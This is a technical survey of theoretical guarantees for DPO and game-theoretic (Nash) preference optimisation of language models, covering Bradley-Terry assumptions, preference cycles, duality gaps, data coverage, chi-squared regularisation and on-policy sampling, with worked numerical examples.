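# Theoretical guarantees for min-max and game-theoretic preference optimisation of language models

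## What is being optimised, and what would count as a guarantee?

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training that shifts a model that already writes fluent text towards the answers people prefer. Raters pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to produce more responses like the ones they picked. One family of algorithms, of which Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best known, minimises a single loss over a dataset of these comparisons. Another family trains the model to perform well in a game against an adversary, usually a rival model. Theorists have proved a fair amount about both families, but their theorems concern different quantities on different scales, so we need to define those quantities first.

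### Policies, preferences and the Bradley-Terry model

A policy π is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, where π(y|x) is the chance that the model answers prompt x with response y. Real models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but most of the theory treats the whole response as one choice. Prompts x come from some distribution ρ. The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training. It usually generates the responses that raters compare, and training keeps the new policy close to it.

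A table of win probabilities represents the raters' preferences. For a prompt x, P(y ≻ y′|x) is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers response y to response y′. P(y ≻ y′|x) and P(y′ ≻ y|x) must sum to one, so a response has a win probability of 0.5 against itself. The term "general preferences" covers any table that meets this condition.

The Bradley-Terry model is much more restrictive. It gives each response a scalar reward r(x,y) and sets

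P(y ≻ y′|x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A reward advantage of ln 3, about 1.1, raises that chance to 75%, and twice that advantage raises it to 90%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, trace the formula to a model of noisy choice. In that model, a rater perceives each response's reward plus an independent random error and picks the response with the larger sum. If the errors follow the standard Gumbel distribution, the probability of each choice is given exactly by the logistic formula. Bradley-Terry therefore describes raters who share one reward scale and differ only by noise.

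### From a reward to the DPO loss

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. It fits a reward r to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts from ρ and responses from π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under π, of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π drifts away, and β sets the price of drifting.

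This problem has an exact solution, which takes two lines. Define the policy

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Put that back into the objective and, for each prompt, it becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π and the second is at its best, zero, when π = π_r. The optimum is therefore the reference policy, reweighted by exp(reward/β). With two equally likely responses and a reward difference of ln 3, the better one ends up favoured 3 to 1 at β = 1, and 59,049 to 1 at β = 0.1.

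Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran this formula backwards. Computing Z(x) would need a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there β log Z(x) cancels. Substituting the logarithmic expression for r into the Bradley-Terry likelihood leaves a loss that contains nothing but the policy:

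L(π) = −E log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) ),

with y⁺ the response the rater preferred and y⁻ the other one. That is DPO. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, with more weight on pairs that the current policy's implied reward puts in the wrong order. The method needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

Rafailov and colleagues also show that the change of variables loses no generality, because every reward function can be represented by some policy's log-ratio, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. The derivation assumes that preferences follow Bradley-Terry and that π ranges over all policies. If π is restricted to a smaller class, that class may not contain the closed-form optimum.

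### A cycle of three responses

The first premise can fail badly. For example, a prompt might have three responses, A, B and C, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.75. A Bradley-Terry reward would have to satisfy r(A) − r(B) = ln 3, r(B) − r(C) = ln 3 and r(C) − r(A) = ln 3. The left-hand sides sum to zero but the right-hand sides sum to 3 ln 3, so no such reward exists. Even a score that only had to rank the preferred response in each pair higher would fail, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

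What DPO learns from data like these depends on which pairs the raters saw. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards are all equal and DPO returns the reference policy unchanged. If they never compare A with C, rewards that fall by ln 3 from A to B and again from B to C fit the data perfectly. The fitted model then predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, when in fact A wins 25%. With a small β, DPO will put nearly all its probability on A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) points out more generally that a fitted reward depends on the policy that generated the data, whereas the table of pairwise probabilities does not.

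Preferences can form a cycle across a population even when each rater is consistent. Munos and colleagues construct a cycle with win rates of 2/3 from three equally common types of people, each with one firm preference and otherwise indifferent. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in a population of such people the three win rates cannot all exceed 2/3. The 0.75 cycle used here therefore requires some raters whose own preferences are cyclic.

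Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no cycle of this kind. They also show that with three or more raters, each drawing a ranking from a standard random model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Real raters may agree more than raters in this random model do. Bradley-Terry also requires more than the absence of cycles. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.75 each, then A must beat C with probability exactly 0.9. If A instead beats C with probability 0.75, there is no cycle, but Bradley-Terry still cannot represent the preferences.

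### The preference game

When no reward exists, "the best policy" needs another meaning. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that a response from π beats one from π′, averaged over prompts. In the preference game two players each pick a policy and each receives its win rate against the other. The two payoffs always sum to one. The first player looks for a policy that solves

max over π, min over π′, of P(π ≻ π′).

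This idea predates its use on language models. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) studied systems such as search engines, which learn from users' choices between two rankings. Earlier work had mostly assumed a Condorcet winner, a single option that beats every other. Dudík and colleagues dropped this assumption and proposed the von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that wins at least half the time against every rival. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. Under the theorem, the order of the max and the min doesn't matter, and since the game is symmetric, the highest win probability each player can guarantee is exactly 0.5. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only von Neumann winner.

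Another reason they preferred this definition to other voting rules is that adding identical copies of an option does not affect a von Neumann winner. Such copies can change the Borda winner, for instance, which is the option with the highest average win rate against a random rival.

Munos and colleagues applied the preference game to language models and called the approach Nash learning from human feedback. A Nash policy is an equilibrium strategy of this game, or equivalently a von Neumann winner.

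For the cycle, the uniform policy is the only Nash policy. Suppose a policy gives A, B and C the probabilities a, b and c. Then A beats this policy with probability 0.5 + 0.25(b − c), B with probability 0.5 + 0.25(c − a), and C with probability 0.5 + 0.25(a − b). The three differences sum to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one response wins more than half the time. They are all zero only when a = b = c = 1/3.

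The duality gap measures how far any other policy is from this:

gap(π) = max over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π) − min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

The gap is the best win rate anyone gets against π, minus the worst win rate π gets. Because these two win rates sum to one, the gap is twice the best opponent's margin above 0.5. A policy that always answers A has a gap of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. One that plays A half the time and B and C a quarter each loses 56.25% of its games to C, for a gap of 0.125. The gap is zero exactly at equilibrium, so the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats a small gap as a formal certificate of approximate alignment. That certificate covers only win rates under the given preference table.

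Papers scale the gap differently, so their constants need converting. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses payoffs from −1 to 1, which doubles the gap. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) reports the shortfall below 0.5, which halves the gap.

### What the KL penalty does to the game

In practice both players also pay for leaving the reference policy. The payoff to the first becomes

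J_β(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The opponent's penalty appears with a plus sign so that the game stays constant-sum. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, the regularised equilibrium. Against a fixed opponent π′, the best reply follows from the same two-line argument as before, with the win rate P(y ≻ π′|x) in the place of the reward. At equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, so

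π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(P(y ≻ π|x)/β).

Now π stands on both sides. DPO could turn its formula into a loss, while here an algorithm has to search for the policy that reproduces itself. Hence the large literature on how fast such searches converge. (Freezing the opponent would bring the closed form back. The method known as IPO does so, and as Cai and colleagues note, it gives up any guarantee against stronger rivals.)

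Suppose the reference policy in the cycle answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Solving the equation numerically gives the following.

| Policy | A | B | C | Best opponent's win rate | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.675 | 0.35 |
| Regularised equilibrium, β = 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.667 | 0.33 |
| Regularised equilibrium, β = 0.025 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.522 | 0.04 |
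| Nash policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.500 | 0 |

Many theorems bound a penalised duality gap, which uses J_β in place of the plain win rate. The policies in both middle rows have a penalised gap of zero. However, the policy for β = 0.25 still loses two games in three to an opponent who always plays C, and is hardly better than the reference policy when measured by the plain win rate.

The same β also has different effects in DPO and in the game. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses, the better of which wins 75% of the time, the reward formula with β = 0.1 favours the better one 59,049 to 1. In the game, the two responses' win rates against any policy differ by only 0.25, so the odds are exp(2.5), about 12 to 1. The gap arises because rewards are unbounded, while win rates cannot exceed 1. A DPO bound and a game-method bound at the same β may therefore apply to policies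 at very different distances from the reference.

### Other adversaries

The adversary need not be a rival policy. It may choose the reward, as in pessimistic methods, which Huang and colleagues describe as evaluating each policy by the least favourable view of the world consistent with the data. It may choose the user group, as in MaxMin-RLHF. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as learning a reward for each subpopulation and updating towards whichever group the model currently serves worst. The adversary may also shift the data, as in the distributionally robust versions of DPO that *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) cites. Or it may move second in a Stackelberg game, where one player commits to a policy and the other replies after seeing it.

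### Three kinds of guarantee

An optimisation guarantee takes the preference table as given and bounds the number of updates an algorithm needs to bring the gap below a chosen level, such as 0.01 for the cycle. Nan and colleagues observe that most analyses of the preference game give this kind of guarantee.

A statistical guarantee is stated in terms of the number of comparisons. The algorithm sees individual votes rather than the true win rate of 0.75, and after 100 votes on one pair the estimated win rate still has a standard error of about 0.04. Reducing that to 0.004 takes 10,000 votes. The votes may come from a fixed log, or the algorithm may choose which comparisons to request next. In the second case, the number of updates and the number of comparisons are linked, because each update changes which responses the model produces and therefore which pairs the raters see. Tiapkin and colleagues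 therefore count updates and queries separately.

Optimisation and statistical theorems each tend to assume that the problem the other studies is already solved. An optimisation result usually assumes exact win rates at every step. Some statistical results assume a minimax oracle, a subroutine that solves the estimated game exactly whenever the algorithm calls it. Nan and colleagues count this assumption among the main weaknesses of earlier work.

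The remaining kind of guarantee concerns the quality of the exact solution, assuming an algorithm has found it. In the cycle, the uniform policy never loses more than half the time on average, but each response it gives loses to some other response 75% of the time. Convergence rates don't show whether that is a good outcome for the person who typed the prompt.

### Which policy does the theorem cover?

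Many algorithms for games produce a sequence of policies that never converges. For example, an algorithm that always switches to the best reply to its latest policy moves from "always A" to "always C", then to "always B", then back to "always A". After every third step, the mixture of all policies so far is uniform and has a gap of zero, but the final policy is always pure and has a gap of 0.5. An average-iterate guarantee bounds the gap of the mixture, and a last-iterate guarantee bounds the gap of the final policy alone.

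Practical methods change the policy more gradually. Mirror descent, the most common, multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × its current win rate) and renormalises, where η is the step size. Munos and colleagues point out that the policies may still keep oscillating around the equilibrium. This matters for language models because using the mixture means storing every past model and picking one at random for each prompt. Averaging the networks' weights is not equivalent.

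### What the data must cover, and what the class must contain

Statistical guarantees nearly always depend on concentrability, also called coverage, which measures how much more probability a policy puts on responses than the policy that generated the data does. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over prompts and responses. Huang and colleagues use the average of that ratio under π, which is never larger than the maximum.

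With the 80/10/10 reference policy, the uniform policy has a largest ratio of 3.3 and an average ratio of 2.4. For "Always C", both are 10. A guarantee under single-policy concentrability depends only on the ratio for the target policy, which is 3.3 if the target is the uniform policy. Under all-policy concentrability, it depends on the largest ratio for any policy in the class, here 10. The difference matters little with three responses. But if the reference policy produces some response once in a million tries, and the class contains a policy that always gives it, the all-policy ratio is a million, even when the response is worthless. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the all-policy condition as requiring a highly exploratory dataset.

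Coverage is harder in games because the data must cover pairs of responses. If we draw 1,000 pairs from the 80/10/10 policy, about 660 pair a response with itself, 160 compare A with B, 160 compare A with C, and only 20 compare B with C. The estimated win rate between B and C therefore has a standard error of about 0.1, and the equilibrium depends on it as much as on the other two win rates.

The KL penalty gives some protection by limiting the ratio of the regularised equilibrium to the reference policy. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the formula for the equilibrium implies that this ratio is at most exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and almost 500 million at β = 0.05. Many of the bounds contain factors exponential in 1/β, and much recent work aims to remove them.

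Realisability is the assumption that the true object lies in the class being searched. For Zhao and colleagues that object is the reward function, and for Huang and colleagues it is the optimal policy. Nan and colleagues also need the class to contain the result of a mirror-descent step from nearly any policy in it. The assumption fails when a Bradley-Terry model is fitted to the cycle. With equal numbers of comparisons of all three pairs, the model predicts 0.5 for each, and more comparisons do not reduce its error of 0.25.

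## What has been proved about DPO itself?

Nearly all theorems about DPO assume that preferences follow Bradley-Terry and that the policy class contains the optimum of the KL-penalised problem. If both assumptions hold, and the comparisons are unlimited and cover every response, DPO finds that optimum exactly. With a finite dataset, the learned policy gets less reward than the optimum, and the gap depends on how far policies in the class can differ from the data distribution.

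### Why every policy in the class matters

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R. Let J(π) be the expected reward of a policy π, without the KL penalty, and let the comparator π* be any policy whose reward we would like to match. Huang and colleagues use two steps to bound the shortfall J(π*) − J(π̂) of the trained policy π̂.

The first step bounds the statistical error. DPO in effect fits a reward, r̂ = β log(π̂/π_ref), to the comparisons. Let ε² be the mean squared error of the fitted reward difference between two responses drawn from the reference policy. With n comparisons and |Π| policies in the class, ε² shrinks like log|Π|/n. The constant in front grows exponentially with R, because it is hard to tell large reward differences apart using votes. For example, a difference of 5 gives a win rate of 99.3%, and a difference of 6 gives 99.8%.

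The second step is a change of measure. The fitted reward is accurate on responses from the reference policy, but π̂ produces different responses. Let C(π) be the average of π/π_ref under π, which is the average-ratio version of concentrability. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the typical error on responses from π is at most √C(π) · ε. Applying this to both policies gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (√C(π*) + √C(π̂)) · ε.

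We can choose a comparator that the data cover well, but we can't choose π̂, which may be whichever policy benefits most from the errors in r̂. A bound that holds before we know π̂ therefore has to use the largest C(π) in the class. Huang and colleagues note that this dependence is inherent to DPO and other methods without pessimism, rather than a result of a loose proof.

Leaving badly covered policies out of the class would help, but it might also exclude DPO's own target. The target multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β)/Z. Suppose one response has reward R, all others have reward 0, and the reference policy produces the good one with probability below exp(−R/β). Then Z is at most 2, so the target makes the good response at least exp(R/β)/2 times as likely as the reference policy does. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 times. A larger β shrinks this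 factor but also holds the target closer to the reference policy, which lowers its reward. For that loss to vanish as the data size n grows, β has to fall like a power of 1/n, but exp(R/β) then grows faster than n and makes the bound useless.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which DPO fails this way. The reference policy gives a decent response (reward 0.5) half the time, an excellent one (reward 1) once in 2,000 tries, a poor one (reward 0) equally often, and filler (reward 0) otherwise. The class contains two candidate reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of the excellent and poor responses. In about 13.5% of datasets of 1,000 comparisons, neither rare response appears, so both candidates fit equally well and DPO may choose the wrong one. If it does, at β = 0.05 it gives the poor response 96% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.02, compared with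 0.25 for the reference policy.

The decent response drops from 50% to 4% and filler nearly vanishes, so every response in the data loses probability. This is one way DPO can lower the probability of preferred and rejected responses together, as practitioners have often seen. A β of about 0.145 would have avoided most of the damage here (average reward 0.47), but Huang and colleagues also give a more elaborate construction in which no β works.

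### A penalty that matches the error

Their remedy, χ² preference optimisation (χPO), replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z = π/π_ref, and clips extreme values. This corresponds to adding the χ² divergence, D(π) = (C(π) − 1)/2, to the KL penalty. The χ² term grows in proportion to C(π), while KL can grow as slowly as log C(π). For example, a policy that always gives a response with probability one in a million under π_ref has C = 1,000,000 but a KL divergence of only 13.8.

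The proof starts from the same statistical error ε and the same change of measure. Huang and colleagues then show that the χPO policy maximises its own fitted reward minus β times both penalties. It therefore scores at least as well as the comparator on that objective. Rearranging this inequality splits the shortfall into a part for the comparator and a part for π̂. The comparator's part is of order √C(π*) · ε + βC(π*), where the second term is the price of penalising a good policy. The part for π̂ is at most

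√C(π̂) · ε − β D(π̂) ≤ ε + ε²/(2β).

The right-hand side no longer contains π̂. If the policy drifts, the possible error grows like √D but the penalty grows like D, so the penalty eventually exceeds the error. A KL penalty grows too slowly to do this. For the one-in-a-million policy, the error term is 1,000ε, but the KL penalty is only 13.8β.

Adding the parts and choosing the best β gives a shortfall of order

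V e^(2R) √( C(π*) log|Π| / n ),

where V bounds the differences between fitted rewards. Only the comparator's coverage appears. In the four-response example, "always give the decent response" has C = 2. With the same wrong reward and the same β = 0.05, χPO gives that response over 99% of the time and earns 0.497. It doesn't find the excellent response, but no method could from a dataset that lacks it.

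The best β for this guarantee depends on C(π*), and if C(π*) is unknown, the bound contains C(π*) instead of its square root. The policy class must contain the optimum for the new penalty, which is a different policy from DPO's target. The factor e^(2R) remains, and Huang and colleagues regard it as intrinsic to Bradley-Terry. The guarantee itself also depends on Bradley-Terry, since no comparable guarantee is possible for general preferences (see "How much logged preference data is enough to find an equilibrium?").

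A simpler fix is to add a supervised loss that raises the likelihood of responses from the reference policy. The existing proofs require a convex policy class, one that contains every mixture of its members. Neural network policy classes aren't convex, and without convexity the fix also fails on the four-response example.

### The summarisation test

Huang and colleagues compared the two losses on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, using Pythia-1b, a billion-parameter language model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The figures are win rates over three seeds, with standard errors.

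| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

DPO collapses at the smaller β and χPO doesn't, as the theory predicts. But in the top row, which is the standard way to run DPO, both methods do best and their results are indistinguishable. So the experiment is good evidence that χPO tolerates bad settings, but little evidence on whether it beats well-tuned DPO. Comparing the two at equal β also somewhat favours χPO, because it adds a second penalty to DPO's.

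### Pessimism from calibrated intervals

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, measure the uncertainty in the rewards and build it into the loss. They fit a pilot DPO policy to some of the labelled comparisons and use the rest to check how well the pilot predicts votes. For each pair of responses, they use this check to construct a set of reward differences that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. They then train the final policy on fresh prompts, which need no labels, to maximise its expected log-likelihood under the worst difference in each set.

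The probability is an average over prompts, so the sets may miss more often on some kinds of prompt. The guarantee also assumes that votes follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the true vote probabilities differ from the model's by Δ on average, the chance of a miss can rise to α(1 + Δ/γ), where γ is a second tuning parameter, smaller than α. With α = 0.1 and Δ = γ = 0.05, it can double from 10% to 20%.

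The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the final policy's KL-penalised shortfall, and both shrink at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of unlabelled prompts. The lower bound also contains a bias from the width of the sets, which extra unlabelled prompts don't remove. In the main language-model test, with Qwen3-8B, the method predicted 66.6% of pairwise preferences correctly, compared with 66.5% for plain DPO.

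### What a fixed dataset cannot do

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) determine whether the dependence on coverage is a defect of DPO or would affect any method, for policies whose log-ratio to the reference policy is a linear function of known features. They measure coverage by how much more the features vary under the target than under the sampling policy. C, the worst value of this factor over all sampling policies within a given distance of the target, can grow exponentially in 1/β.

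No method using n comparisons sampled from the reference policy can guarantee a KL divergence from the target below order C/n once n is large. The proof constructs a set of nearly uniform targets and a reference policy that almost never produces the responses needed to tell them apart. This limit also applies to χPO. Its guarantee is strong only against comparators that the data cover, and the data cover these targets badly.

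### Sampling from the current policy

The limit no longer applies if raters keep comparing new responses. In on-policy DPO, the current policy generates a batch of response pairs, raters label them, and DPO trains the next policy on that batch, keeping the original reference policy in the loss. Kim and colleagues prove that this method converges quickly without deliberate exploration.

In their argument, if the current policy's parameters are within distance d of the target's, the squared distance after the next round is of order C(d)/n, where n is the batch size and C(d) is the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance d of it. A closer policy covers the target better, so its batch is more informative and brings the next policy closer. If n exceeds a multiple of the initial C, the distance shrinks by a constant factor every round until it reaches a floor set by the batch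 size.

To reach a distance δ, a method with fixed data needs on the order of C/δ² comparisons, while on-policy DPO needs about the larger of 1/(β²δ²) and C log(1/(βδ)). For example, with C = 22,000, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the fixed-data method needs about 220 million comparisons and on-policy DPO needs about one million.

These figures omit constants, which are large here and include a factor of at least the number of features. The theorem also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a realisable target, and a target policy that varies in every feature direction. The figure for on-policy DPO still includes the initial C roughly once per round, whereas the offline figure multiplies C by 1/δ².

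That initial phase can be prohibitively long. Suppose the best response has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, which otherwise always gives the same mediocre answer. Nearly every on-policy pair then consists of two identical responses, from which DPO learns nothing, so the policy stays where it is. Nan and colleagues describe this as the general weakness of passive online DPO, which at small β may miss a good response for exponentially many rounds.

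XPO, an algorithm by Xie and colleagues, addresses this by adding one term to the loss. Each round pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, and the extra term lowers the likelihood of the reference policy's responses. Probability then moves towards responses that the reference policy rarely gives, unless the comparisons collected so far count against them. This is optimism, the opposite of the pessimism in χPO. The extra term is the supervised loss from the offline fix with its sign reversed, but Huang and colleagues point out that XPO's proof needs no convexity. According to Nan and colleagues, XPO's regret bound (which limits the reward given up over all rounds) avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β. The bound still has a factor exponential in the reward range R.

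Kim and colleagues remove the dependence on C in another way. They draw half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, chosen in advance to cover every feature direction. Two rounds are then enough, with a number of comparisons polynomial in the number of features, 1/β and 1/δ. Constructing that distribution requires solving an optimisation problem over all responses to every prompt, which is possible for a short list of candidates but not for free text.

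### Fewer updates with the right pairs

Those results are stated in terms of the number of comparisons, and assume that each DPO loss is minimised exactly. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, count gradient updates instead, and assume that the exact gradient is available. They study a tabular policy, with Bradley-Terry preferences and rewards between 0 and 1. They measure error as the largest gap, over all pairs of responses, between the true reward difference and the one the policy implies.

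If training samples pairs uniformly, the error after T updates is at most 0.588^T. This is linear convergence, and there is a three-response example in which uniform sampling can do no better. With a special sampler, the bound becomes 0.611^(2^T − 1), which is quadratic convergence, meaning that each update roughly squares the error. After five updates, the bound is 0.07 with uniform sampling and 0.0000002 with the special sampler.

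The difference comes from the shape of the logistic function. The gradient for a pair is the gap between two win probabilities, which is approximately the reward error times the slope of the logistic function at that pair's reward difference. The slope is 0.25 for evenly matched responses and lower for lopsided pairs, so no single step size suits all of them. Sampling each pair in proportion to one over its slope cancels this variation. For a reward difference z, one over the slope equals 2 + e^z + e^(−z), so the sampler mixes uniform pairs (the 2) with pairs that match a response the policy has promoted against one it has demoted (the exponentials). With the right step size, one update then removes the whole first-order error.

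With noisy gradients, the error falls quickly to a multiple of the noise level and stays there. Shi and colleagues have no such guarantee for uniform sampling. They also tested a version adapted for language models that samples from the current policy instead of uniformly. On the Safe-RLHF dataset, it reached a win rate of 80.7% after three rounds, against 73.3% for ordinary DPO and 78.3% for on-policy DPO. Most of the gain over ordinary DPO therefore came from on-policy sampling alone. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results.

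### When the policy class is too small

All of these guarantees fail if the policy class doesn't contain the target. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) derives what DPO converges to in that case, still assuming that Bradley-Terry holds and that votes are unlimited. Each policy in the class implies a reward, which predicts win rates. DPO selects the policy whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair of responses weighted by how often raters compared it. If the class contains the target, the weights don't matter because a perfect fit exists, but otherwise they can determine which policy DPO selects.

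Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a uniform reference policy. The policies in the class have a single parameter θ and give the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making the first response more likely makes the second, which is the best, less likely. With β = 1 and nearly all comparisons between the first and third responses, DPO moves θ to about 1 because the first usually wins. The probability of the best response falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. If raters had compared only the first and second responses, DPO would have moved θ to −0.5 and raised the average reward to 2.2.

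The older two-stage method does better here. A separate reward model can represent all three rewards even though the policy class can't, and optimising the penalised reward within the class then gives θ of about −1 and an average reward of 2.42. So DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback for tabular policies, but this equivalence can fail for the neural networks that people actually train. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a variant that adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that the policy class restricts the implied reward less.

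### When Bradley-Terry is false

A cycle leads to the same kind of dependence on sampling, even for a tabular policy. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, consider pairs in which both responses come independently from a sampling distribution μ. They show that, with unlimited data, DPO's fitted rewards r satisfy, for every response y,

Σ μ(y′) P(y ≻ y′) = Σ μ(y′) σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

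where both sums run over all responses y′. The fitted model reproduces each response's average win rate against μ, but it need not get any individual pair right.

They then prove that the DPO solution is the same for every μ if and only if Bradley-Terry holds exactly. If Bradley-Terry holds, the true rewards satisfy the equation whatever μ is, so the solution doesn't change. Conversely, if μ puts nearly all its weight on two responses, the fitted model must match the true win rate for that pair. A solution that is the same for every μ must therefore match the win rate for every pair, which makes the preferences Bradley-Terry.

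In the 0.75 cycle, DPO left the reference policy unchanged when pairs were sampled uniformly, but not when they are sampled from the 80/10/10 reference policy. The average win rates against that policy are 0.5 for A, 0.325 for B and 0.675 for C, and the fitted rewards are about 0, −0.75 and 0.75. At β = 0.1, the DPO policy outputs C more than 99% of the time and loses to B three times in four. Its duality gap is almost 0.5, compared with 0.35 before training. More data would not help, because these figures already assume unlimited votes.

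It is harder to say how often real preferences violate Bradley-Terry. Chen and colleagues used human ratings from Nvidia's HelpSteer data to build preference tables for 7,497 prompts with four responses each. Only 118 of the tables they kept contained a cycle, but about a third of all the tables lacked the strongly consistent ranking that Bradley-Terry implies. They compared every pair of responses on a randomly chosen attribute, such as correctness or verbosity, so these figures partly reflect how they built the tables.

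With on-policy sampling, DPO can go round the cycle much as an algorithm that always plays the best reply does. Chen and colleagues analyse this loop for a uniform initial policy. Let λ be the share of sampling that comes from the current policy, with the rest uniform, and let w be the weight of the current policy in the reference policy for the next round. For the 0.75 cycle, the policies keep rotating around the uniform policy, without settling on it, whenever

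w² + λ²/(3β²) ≥ 1.

With a fixed reference policy (w = 0) and fully on-policy sampling (λ = 1), this happens for every β up to 0.577, a range that includes all the usual settings. At β = 0.1, an on-policy share of 18% is enough. They also prove a condition under which the loop always converges, but for this cycle at β = 0.1 it allows an on-policy share of at most 0.3%, and it becomes stricter when some responses are rare.

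Even if Bradley-Terry is true, replacing the reference policy with the latest policy every round (w = 1) eventually makes the policy always give the highest-reward response, provided the responses have distinct rewards. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so the KL penalty limits the change in each round but not the total drift. Kim and colleagues warn against this practice for the same reason.

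Kim and colleagues prove that DPO with a fixed reference policy converges quickly under Bradley-Terry preferences, although almost the same algorithm rotates when preferences form a cycle. Under Bradley-Terry, the target is the same whichever policy generated the batch, so fresh samples only make the estimate more precise. With cyclic preferences, each new policy changes the average win rates that DPO fits, and this changes the target.

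## What does the equilibrium policy promise, even if found exactly?

Even if an algorithm finds the equilibrium exactly, from the true preference table, it is still unclear how good the policy is for the people who use it. The basic guarantee is that, without a KL penalty, the policy wins at least half its comparisons against any rival.

### The 50% guarantee and the KL penalty

The Nash policy π* wins at least half the time against any rival policy π′. When both players use π*, each wins half the time, because P(π* ≻ π*) = 1/2. At an equilibrium neither player gains by switching, so a player who switches to π′ wins at most half the time against π*.

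The argument uses nothing about preferences except that the two directions of each comparison sum to one.

In the penalised game, the same argument applies to J_β instead of the win rate. Write π_β for the regularised equilibrium. Its payoff against itself is 1/2, and no opponent can push the payoff below that. Writing out J_β(π_β, π′) ≥ 1/2 and moving the penalties to the right-hand side gives

P(π_β ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 + β KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) − β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

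π_β is still guaranteed a win rate of at least one half against rivals no further from the reference policy than itself. The guarantee is weaker against more distant rivals and can disappear.

In the three-response cycle with the 80/10/10 reference policy, a rival that always answers C has a KL divergence of ln 10, about 2.3, from the reference policy. At β = 0.025, the equilibrium policy's divergence is 0.50, so the bound guarantees that it wins at least 45.5% of games against this rival. It wins 47.8%. At β = 0.25, the bound is negative and therefore guarantees nothing, and the equilibrium policy wins only a third of the games. The difference between the true win rate and the bound is exactly β KL(π′ ‖ π_β), which is what the rival gives up by playing π′ instead of its best reply.

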